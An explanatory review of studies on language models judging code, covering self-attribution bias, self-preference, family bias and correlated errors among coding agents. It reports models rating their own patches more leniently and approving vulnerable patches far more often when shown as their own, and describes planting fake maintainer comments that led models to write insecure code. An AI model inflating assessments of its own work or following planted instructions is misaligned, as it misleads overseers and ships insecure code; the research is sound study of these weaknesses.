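Petrova and Vejsiu's account of "Wait" contradicts the rest of their theory. When $\rho \geq 1$, the range where the theory predicts a blind spot, $\kappa^{*}$ is zero or negative, so any word should trigger correction. They call the threshold vacuous in that range and state that the model first needs reinforcement learning to lower $\rho$, but "Wait" worked on Tsui's ordinary models without further training. Their example of "Wait" succeeding uses $\rho = 0.95$, where their first theorem rules out a blind spot. They also state a theorem that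 $\kappa$ must be above the threshold, but their proof of it concludes that $\kappa$ must be below.

Petrova and Vejsiu report measurements for four models. The two ordinary text models had estimated values of $\rho$ above 1 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while the two reasoning models had values below 1 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. These results fit the theory, but almost any quantity that differs between ordinary and reasoning models would show the same pattern. The four blind spots average 36%, whereas the main results table, which supposedly covers the same four models, gives 64.5% before any intervention. That figure is the same as Tsui's average for his 14 models, so it may not be a new measurement.

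The theory is best treated as an untested hypothesis. A fair test would estimate $\rho$ for the same planted error in both positions. If $\rho$ were the same in both, it could not explain why the model's behaviour differs between them.

### Models rating patches

Reasoning models had little of Tsui's blind spot, but Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related effect in code review that also occurs in reasoning models, so current coding tools may not be free of the problem. They use *self-attribution bias* to mean a model's tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

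The code came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. A model received the issue and the relevant files and wrote a patch in one attempt. The benchmark's tests determined whether the patch was correct, and a model rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale without seeing the test results. Khullar and colleagues report testing ten models but list eleven. All date from 2024 or 2025 and include Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

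The rating took place in one of three formats:

- *New context*: the patch stood in the user's message in a new conversation.
- *Previous turn*: the patch stood in the conversation as an earlier message from the model, and the user then asked for a rating.
- *Same turn*: the request was to write a patch and rate it in a single reply.

To measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from wrong ones, Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

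$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

Random ratings give an AUROC of 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separate correct from incorrect code give 1. When most of the code is correct, a reviewer can get high accuracy by approving everything, but this does not raise its AUROC.

Suppose a reviewer gives two passing patches 9 and 8 and two failing patches 5 and 3. Each passing patch scores higher than each failing one, so AUROC is 1. If every rating rises by a point, AUROC stays at 1, even though the failing patches are now closer to the score required for a merge. If instead only the 5 rises, to 9, the four pairings of a passing patch with a failing one yield two wins, a tie and a loss, and AUROC drops to 0.63. A fall in AUROC therefore means that the ratings of wrong patches have moved closer to those of correct ones, while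 a general rise in leniency would not change it.

The reviewer's AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Out of every 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong patch, it therefore ordered about 1, 8 and 11 wrongly, respectively. Ratings rose most for wrong patches, perhaps partly because correct patches already had high ratings and little room to rise. Whatever the reason, the ratings became less useful for telling correct patches from wrong ones.

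Khullar and colleagues also tested decisions to approve a patch. They planted fake maintainer comments in the project's files that called for insecure code, such as code that would let an attacker run commands on the server. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so every patch reviewed contained a vulnerability. In one setting, a reviewer was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the reviewer's own. The test included no safe patches, so it cannot show whether the format also affected their approval. Even so, such an increase in approvals of vulnerable code is a serious failure in any reviewer that decides what to merge.

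### Which model rated whose code

A comparison of ratings isolates the effect of the format only if the same model rates the same code throughout, but some of the study's comparisons don't meet this condition. According to the caption of the chart illustrating the AUROC figures, GPT-5 wrote all the code in it. GPT-5 rated that code as its own, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as an outside reviewer.

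| AUROC | Rater of GPT-5's code | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.92 | GPT-5 both times | New context → previous turn |
| 0.99 → 0.89 | GPT-5 both times | New context → same turn |
| 0.99 → 0.92 | Claude Sonnet 4 → GPT-5 | The rater, and so whether the code is its own |

The first two rows support the claim about format. The last row is weaker evidence because Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 differ in more than which of them wrote the code. Sonnet 4 may be a better judge of patches or less sensitive to the format. The study also reports these figures inconsistently. The main text names Sonnet 4 as the reviewer in both halves of the last comparison, which contradicts the caption. It also gives a same-turn figure of 0.99 for an outside reviewer although, according to the methods section, the study would present no same-turn results for other models' code.

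Better evidence that a model treats its own code differently comes from having models rate both their own and one another's patches. For each pairing of rater and author, Khullar and colleagues calculated how much ratings rose from the new-context format to the previous-turn format. Comparing these increases for a single rater changes only who wrote the patch. The rise was largest when a model rated its own patches and often small or absent when it rated another model's. Presenting a patch as the rater's own previous turn therefore does not always make the rater more lenient.

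In a discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers reported that models showed hardly any systematic leniency towards their own patches when they rated them in a new context that didn't present the patches as theirs. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding for older models. The leniency seems to require both a patch that the model really wrote and a conversation that presents it as the model's own.

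Khullar and colleagues suppose that a model can somehow tell its own patch from one that a researcher has placed under its name, but they do not identify how. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models' ability to recognise their own code depends on surface features that an editor can remove. If models recognise their own patches by the same features, rewriting a patch in a neutral style might reduce the leniency even within one conversation, but the SWE-bench experiments did not test this.

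One commenter on *Self-Attribution Bias* questioned whether the models could judge correctness well, because nearly all of them seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. Such ratings are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99. Reviewers that could separate passing from failing patches almost perfectly should give the stronger model higher average ratings, assuming that more of its patches pass. The exact value of 0.99 is therefore somewhat doubtful. The comparison between formats is less affected, since a poor judge can still become more lenient when a patch is presented as its own.

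### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate insecure patches more leniently when told the patches are their own. In the new-context format, some prompts described the patch as the reviewer's own work, some attributed it to another model, and some did not mention an author. Each reviewer's average ratings under these three conditions usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier message.

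Labels can matter for other kinds of text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave models identical research proposals under different labels and found that the stated author significantly shifted the ratings, while the actual author did not. The proposals had no tests to show whether they were right, which may have made the judges easier to sway. For code, hiding the author's name does no harm, but the SWE-bench results give little reason to expect it to help much as long as the review continues in the conversation that produced the patch.

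Khullar and colleagues found no consistent change in the bias when they varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could use to rate the security risk of patches. This test covered only one model on one task. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes earlier evidence that the effect of reasoning effort on a judge differs between model families, so the result may not hold for other families.

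Reasoning models can do well on Tsui's benchmark and still show self-attribution bias because the two experiments put them in different situations. Tsui's models encountered the error while still working on the problem, and reasoning models learn in training to go back and repair their work at that stage. A patch presented in the conversation as a finished answer is past that stage, and any bug still in it has survived those repairs.

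### What a new conversation should change

If the same model rates the same patch differently depending on where the patch appears, the conversation causes the difference. Reviewing the patch in a new conversation should remove that part of the failure. On the SWE-bench patches, this would raise AUROC from about 0.9 back to 0.99, if those figures hold up. Khullar and colleagues describe the failure as relatively easy to avoid by moving the material under review into a new context. They add that developers have a reason not to do this, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier computation and so costs less.

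The new-context format both put the patch in the user's message and dropped the earlier conversation, so the study does not show whether pasting the patch into a user message in the same conversation would be enough. Tsui's results on reasoning problems suggest that this might help, but the conversation would still contain the model's original version of the patch.

The size of the effect in ordinary use is also unclear. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges with simple prompts and did not test long sessions in which a coding agent reads files, runs commands and revises its plans. Those sessions contain far more of the model's earlier reasoning, which might make the model more likely to keep a mistaken approach, but they also contain test results and error messages that might make this less likely.

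Starting a new conversation fixes only part of the problem. The model still lacks any rule it lacked before, and a reviewer that misreads the request as the generator did will still approve the function that keeps one copy of every item. The small models Tsui tested failed to correct about nine in ten of their own natural errors even when the errors were presented as the user's, though modern coding models have much more knowledge.

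A common way to test a reviewer is to plant bugs in existing code, or collect faulty code from other authors, and count how many bugs the reviewer finds. Jin and Chen's experiment was of this type. This measures how well a model reviews code it did not write, so it can miss the leniency that appears when the model reviews its own patch in the conversation where it wrote it. Developers who plan to have a model review its own work in this way should test it on patches it has just written, in the same conversation.

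Direct evidence on whether a new conversation improves reviews in practice is mixed so far. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that reviewing in a new conversation worked better than a second review in the same session, but did not establish that it works better than a single self-review.

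## Language models scoring code written by themselves and by other models

Khullar and colleagues' reviewers showed hardly any extra leniency towards their own patches when they rated them in a new conversation. But that observation came from a forum discussion and concerned one benchmark. Other researchers have studied the question directly, using models as *judges* that score or rank outputs instead of correcting them. A judge shows *self-preference* if it rates its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. Self-attribution bias, by contrast, depends on how the conversation presents the output.

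### Eight judges and their own functions

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge one another's code. The models were three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, three sizes of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all from model families that first appeared in 2022 or 2023. The models wrote functions for CoderEval, a benchmark whose problems often depend on other code in a project.

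The researchers first checked the benchmark's tests. They dropped problems where the reference solution failed the tests, or where an empty function or one returning a dummy value passed them. That left 184 problems in Java and 190 in Python. Each model then judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, including those it had written, those written by the other models, and the human-written reference solutions. It received a description and one function at a time, reasoned step by step, and answered yes or no.

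GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but still a poor one. In Java, it approved 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it approved 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. The verdicts of the three weakest judges (the two smaller DeepSeek models and the smallest CodeLlama) had almost no relation to the test results.

Crupi and colleagues examined by hand a sample of cases in which the judge approved incorrect code. They attributed 37% to bugs that the judge missed, 32% to project code that it was not given and 27% to ambiguous descriptions. Missing context does not explain the overall result, because the judges did no better on functions that needed no outside code.

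To look for self-preference, the researchers calculated a *bias coefficient* for each pairing of judge and author. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge approves function $i$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $O_i$ be 1 if the function passes its tests and 0 if it fails. For $n$ functions by one author, the coefficient is

$$bc = \frac{\sum J_i - \sum O_i}{n}$$

Suppose an author writes ten functions, of which four pass. If the judge approves those four and three of the six wrong ones, the coefficient is (7 − 4)/10, or 0.3. A positive value means the judge overrates the author's code. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out, so an inaccurate judge can still have a coefficient of zero.

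The table gives the results for Java. The Python results followed the same pattern.

| Judge | Own code | Average for the other seven models' code | Own code's rank among the eight | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 2nd | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 7th | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | 8th | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 1st | −0.22 |
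| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | 8th | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 8th | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 | joint 2nd | −0.72 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 | 1st | −0.47 |

These judges do not generally favour their own code, which ranks first in two of the eight rows and last in three. Across all 64 pairings of judge and model author, the average coefficient is 0.38 for a judge's own code and 0.37 for other models' code.

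GPT-4-turbo is the exception, which is a problem because it was the only judge worth using. Crupi and colleagues found its preference for its own code statistically significant but classed the effect size as negligible. That seems too dismissive, because a gap of 0.15 means that, for every 100 functions, GPT-4-turbo overcounted the correct ones by 15 more when it had written the functions itself.

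Something other than self-preference may explain the gap. GPT-4-turbo's wrong functions may have been closer to correct than those of the smaller models, which would make them harder for any careful reader to reject. The other judges did not overrate GPT-4-turbo's code in the same way, but most of them could barely tell correct code from wrong, so subtler bugs would have had little effect on their scores.

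The coefficient also depends on how often the author's code is correct. In the example above, the judge approved half of the wrong functions. If a better author writes ten functions, eight of them correct, and the judge approves those eight and one of the two wrong ones, the coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.1. It falls because the better author wrote fewer wrong functions, even though the judge treated both authors alike.

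This matters most for the last column, which covers human programmers. Crupi and colleagues kept only human solutions that passed the tests, so a judge could err only by rejecting correct code, and the coefficient could not be positive. Every judge appears biased against human programmers, and Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. The column does show how often each judge rejected correct human code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of it, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. However, the human solutions cover every problem, including those that no model solved, while the models' correct functions come disproportionately from the easy ones. The higher rejection rate for human code may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems.

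### Separating preference from quality

Many studies of self-preference have used a simpler measure, the rate at which a judge prefers its own answer to another model's. This rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because a strong model's program may be better than a weak model's, and an unbiased judge would then choose it too.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for this by comparing the judge's choices with those of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). These models chose between the same pairs of answers, and their combined verdict served as the *gold judgment*. The *DBG score* is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer minus the share in which the gold judgment is for that answer. The study used prose tasks, such as general instructions, translation and questions about common misconceptions.

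The largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama, as the judge, split them evenly. Qwen's answers won 54.5% of comparisons under the gold judgment, so Qwen had underrated itself, with a DBG score of −2.2 points. Without the correction, its preference would have looked like a slight bias toward itself.

Even with this correction, a model can get a high DBG score because it judges poorly rather than because it favours its own answers. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons against a much larger model's. If the small model picks winners at random, it chooses its own answers 50% of the time and gets a DBG score of 42 points without any bias. Chen and colleagues report a score of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter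 version. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but part of that trend may exist only because larger models are better judges. The gold judgments are also imperfect. They matched human judgments on 74 of 100 pairs of answers.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly open questions and requests for summaries. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the same nine models rated all the answers as judges. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

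$$\text{rating} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

$S$ is the human rating, $\delta_j$ accounts for how lenient judge $j$ is in general, and $\beta_j$ accounts for how strongly its scores vary with quality compared with people's. Each bracket is 1 if the description in it applies and 0 otherwise, and the second excludes the judge's own answers. Self-preference is $\gamma_j$, the bonus an answer gets because the judge wrote it. If $\delta_j$ is 0, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.4 to an unrelated model's.

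GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-preference by this measure. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and the small Llama 3 model underrated its own answers. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 for the strongest judges, but the differences in average score between the best models were also small. The method depends on how well the human ratings measure quality. If a model's answers have a real advantage that human raters miss but the model's scores reflect, the regression counts the difference as bias.

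Newer models do not all favour themselves either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as nearly equal. They counted how often each model picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted the corresponding rate for pairs in which neither answer was the model's own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others' answers most strongly, choosing its own in 19% of comparisons against a baseline of 42%. Only three of the 100 tasks involved code.

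That baseline accounts for judges whose choice changes with the order of the answers, but it does not remove the effect of style, although Yang and colleagues claim that it does. If Sonnet 4.5 writes shorter answers than its rivals and prefers longer ones, it will give its own answers lower scores whether or not it favours its own work. The breakdown by task is also hard to trust, because one Qwen3 model scores 0.124 overall but at least 0.33 in each of three categories that make up 86% of the tasks.

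Tests can settle which code is correct, which makes it easier to tell whether a model's preference for its own code is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used programs, which were checked by running them, along with mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about facts. It separates legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is right, from harmful self-preference, where the judge favours its own wrong answer. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on problems that the judge was bad at solving.

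Even this result needs a comparison in which the judge chooses between a correct answer and another model's wrong answer to the same problem. If the judge picks that wrong answer as often as it picks its own, it is bad at judging the problem rather than biased toward its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats this experiment and three earlier ones, adding a baseline for how well the judge evaluates answers.

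### Favouring the same family

A developer who wants an independent review may use two models from the same company, one to write the code and another to review it. This helps less if judges favour other models from their own family as well as themselves. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude and GPT judges rated other models in their families higher than human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, overrated both older Claude models.

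*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models prefer answers from their own family when no model judges its own answers. It used four families of openly available models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 open-ended prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders.

Awuni and colleagues measured family bias by taking one family's answers and comparing how much support different judges gave them. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 percentage points when the judge was from the same family. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4. Checking instead whether a judge supports its own family more than other families would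 give Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but that measure mostly reflects quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

The result held when the researchers used smaller judges and when they controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. The size of the effect is less certain. In 55% of cases, a judge chose a different winner when the order of the answers changed. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which removed the effect of order but also any real preference in those cases. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the average gain from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

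The two studies disagree slightly about Llama. Llama's gain was the smallest in the panel, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested an earlier version with a different method, which might have missed an effect that small.

Both studies are about prose, and Awuni and colleagues warn that family preference may differ where answers can be checked, as in code. The Java coefficients from Crupi and colleagues allow a rough version of the same comparison. The two GPT judges had an average coefficient of 0.24 on each other's code and 0.16 on code from the six models outside the family. The three more reliable judges from other families had nearly equal averages, 0.37 on GPT code and 0.35 on the rest. This resembles the family preference of GPT judges in *Play Favorites*. But it rests on only two judges, and the GPT models' bugs may have been harder to spot, which would raise the coefficients of judges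 able to spot easier bugs. The CodeLlama judges showed no comparable preference for code from their own family.

### Recognition and familiarity

One explanation for self-preference is that a judge favours output it recognises as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked the strength of a model's self-preference to its ability to recognise its own text. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that the paper's measure of self-preference compared the scores a judge gave to its own and to other models' outputs, so differences in quality may have contributed to the link.

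Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. The usual measure of unfamiliarity is *perplexity*, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

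A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave each token a probability of one in four, on a geometric average. A model tends to give its own text a low perplexity because it generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. Text by a model of the same family should also have low perplexity, so if judges prefer low-perplexity text, they should favor their own family too. If they instead prefer text they recognize as their own, family preference is less expected, unless they mistake a related model's text for their own.

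The panel study supports the familiarity explanation, at least for prose. The judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from their own family and −1.38 for other answers, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers found that the statistical effect of sharing a family fell by 61%, though some family preference remained. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Good answers may be both more predictable and more deserving of a high rating.

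Rewriting gives similar but ambiguous evidence. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same promotional style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Both familiarity and self-recognition predict this fall, because rewriting makes a text less familiar to the model that wrote it and also removes features the model might use to recognise it. Training two models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. Familiarity explains that more naturally, since each model's style would then be more familiar to the other.

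For code, there is some evidence against each explanation. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect program, and sometimes added a note that one of them came from the judge's own model family. If the judge favours its family, the note should raise accuracy when it is attached to the correct program and lower it when it is attached to the wrong one. These were the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

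| Note on one program | Accuracy with the note on the correct program | Accuracy with the note on the wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| "Your own model family" | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| A refined revision of the other | 76.7% | 65.5% |

The accuracies without a note differ because the judge did better when the correct program came second. Telling the judge that a program came from its own family barely affected its choices, while telling it that a program had been refined shifted them by nine or ten points in each direction. This suggests that being told about a shared origin is not enough to make the judge favour a program. But Zhao and colleagues varied only the label, so they did not test whether the judge would recognise and favour code that its family had written.

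Familiarity does not easily explain Gu and colleagues' finding that models judged their own wrong programs no less accurately than other models' wrong programs. Still, the way a program is written does affect the verdict it receives. Crupi and colleagues took 332 functions that both GPT judges had rightly approved and made small changes that preserved their behaviour, such as renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. The changes may not have made the code less familiar, however, and some verdicts might have changed even if the judge had seen the original function again.

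A judge may also approve its own wrong program because it makes the same mistake reading the code that it made writing it. This would explain why harmful self-preference persists on problems that the judge solves badly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* also found that harmful self-preference falls when the judge reasons at length before its verdict. Repeated mistakes would explain this too, since more reasoning gives the judge a chance to solve the problem correctly.

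## Shared mistakes and verification within and across model families

A model reviewing its own code will approve a mistake if it repeats the misreading that caused it. A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistake, so its value as a reviewer depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Software engineers asked this question about human programmers long before language models could write code.

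### Separate teams, common failures

In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them give. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

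In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of these joint failures came from a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

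A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had given a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence predicts only the first term. The second term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others.

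Suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard, each version fails on a random half of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they fail together on 2.5%, ten times as often. The correlation between their failures is 0.47, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

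The same argument applies to reviewers, because two reviewers with nothing in common will still miss the same defects if some defects are hard to see. A correlation of about 0.5, which halves the number of additional defects a second reviewer finds in the earlier example, can therefore arise without shared training. To show that shared training also matters, researchers have to find that related models miss more of the same defects than unrelated models do when reviewing the same code.

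### The experiment repeated with coding agents

*N*-version programming was expensive because it needed several teams, but a language model can write another version in minutes. *Galapagos* (2024) used models to produce variants of an existing program. That program already reflects one reading of the specification, so this design cannot show whether models would misread a specification in the same way.

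Ron and colleagues gave coding agents Knight and Leveson's original specification. They used 69 combinations of five products (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models and three programming languages. Each combination produced one program, and the 48 programs that passed 200 random tests were given a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

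Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. This comparison understates the overlap because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance coincidences with the others account for about 85 of the expected 115. Without that program, only about 30 joint failures would be expected, but the observed count would still be at least 419, because the programs in each of the three languages had 419 joint failures among themselves.

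Most failing programs contained the same geometric mistake. The failures were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions, which both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

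The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several products. The 21 programs with failures form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs from the same product and 55% of pairs from different products. But the mistake was avoidable, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first screening failed any test.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. A majority can outvote one bad program, but not two that share the circle mistake. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. That conclusion needs some caution, because the baseline is an average program and every Codex program failed less often than the average group. The study also covers only one specification, with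 one program from each combination.

### Twelve models on contest problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five languages and three prompts. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the other tests the remaining solutions failed.

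If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. For example, programs that fail three and four of ten tests should share 1.2 failures. The share of pairs with significantly more shared failures than this was 65.9% on ordinary tests and 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

The formula assumes that every test is equally hard, so tests that are hard for all programs could account for much of this excess. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reduce it by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, though difficulty still varies within each group. A more informative comparison is between pairs of programs from the same model and pairs from different models, because both face the same tests. Pairs from the same model shared more failures, and the gap was about twice as large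 on edge cases as on ordinary tests. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

The researchers also measured how much of the accuracy gain expected from independent failures a majority vote achieves. For example, if a vote raises accuracy from 88% for single programs to 90%, when independent failures would raise it to 93%, it achieves two of the five possible points, or 0.4 of the gain. In the experiment, groups of three programs from one model achieved 0.27 of the gain, and groups that mixed models achieved 0.44. All 12 models did better in mixed groups. These figures suggest that using a different model adds more independence than another attempt by the same model, but that even mixed groups miss more than half of the possible gain.

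The direction of this result is better supported than its exact size. Nogueira and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.88 for single programs, where reliability means passing every test. But their other counts imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. Averaging by problem might explain part of the difference. Mixing models did not make up for choosing a weaker one, since the best mixed pair reached a reliability of 0.97 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS reached 0.98 alone.

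Programs can also share a misunderstanding without failing the same tests. In one problem, programs had to determine which values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two reviewers might share this misunderstanding even if a count of their joint failures made them look independent.

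### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see whether two models make the same mistake, because each wrong answer is recorded. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, HELM with 71 models and Hugging Face's with 349. In a smaller experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

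When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. The table gives the estimated increase in percentage points. For accuracy, the figure is the sum of the separate and joint effects of both models being one standard deviation above average.

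| Feature of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same base architecture | Not measured | 7.6 |
| Both models more accurate | 13.5 | 5.0 |

On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than the developer in whether models shared mistakes. Replacing one leading company's model with another's may therefore add little independence, at least on questions like these. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more.

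Developer names can also be a misleading guide to which models share mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both answered wrongly. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Besides shared training, models may agree because a wrong option is especially plausible or because the answer key contains a mistake. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Such questions probably make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in how hard the questions are or how close the wrong answers are to being right.

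They also used one model's answers as the key for grading the other models, which shows how shared mistakes affect judging. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer exactly when it gave the same answer itself. If it is wrong on half of the questions that another model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the other model's errors. In the study, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

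Goel, Strüber and colleagues addressed a related problem of measurement. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

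Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the models' observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions should agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 88%, then $\kappa_p$ is 0.36. Two models that are each 50% accurate reach the same score by agreeing on only 57%, because they would agree on 33% by chance.

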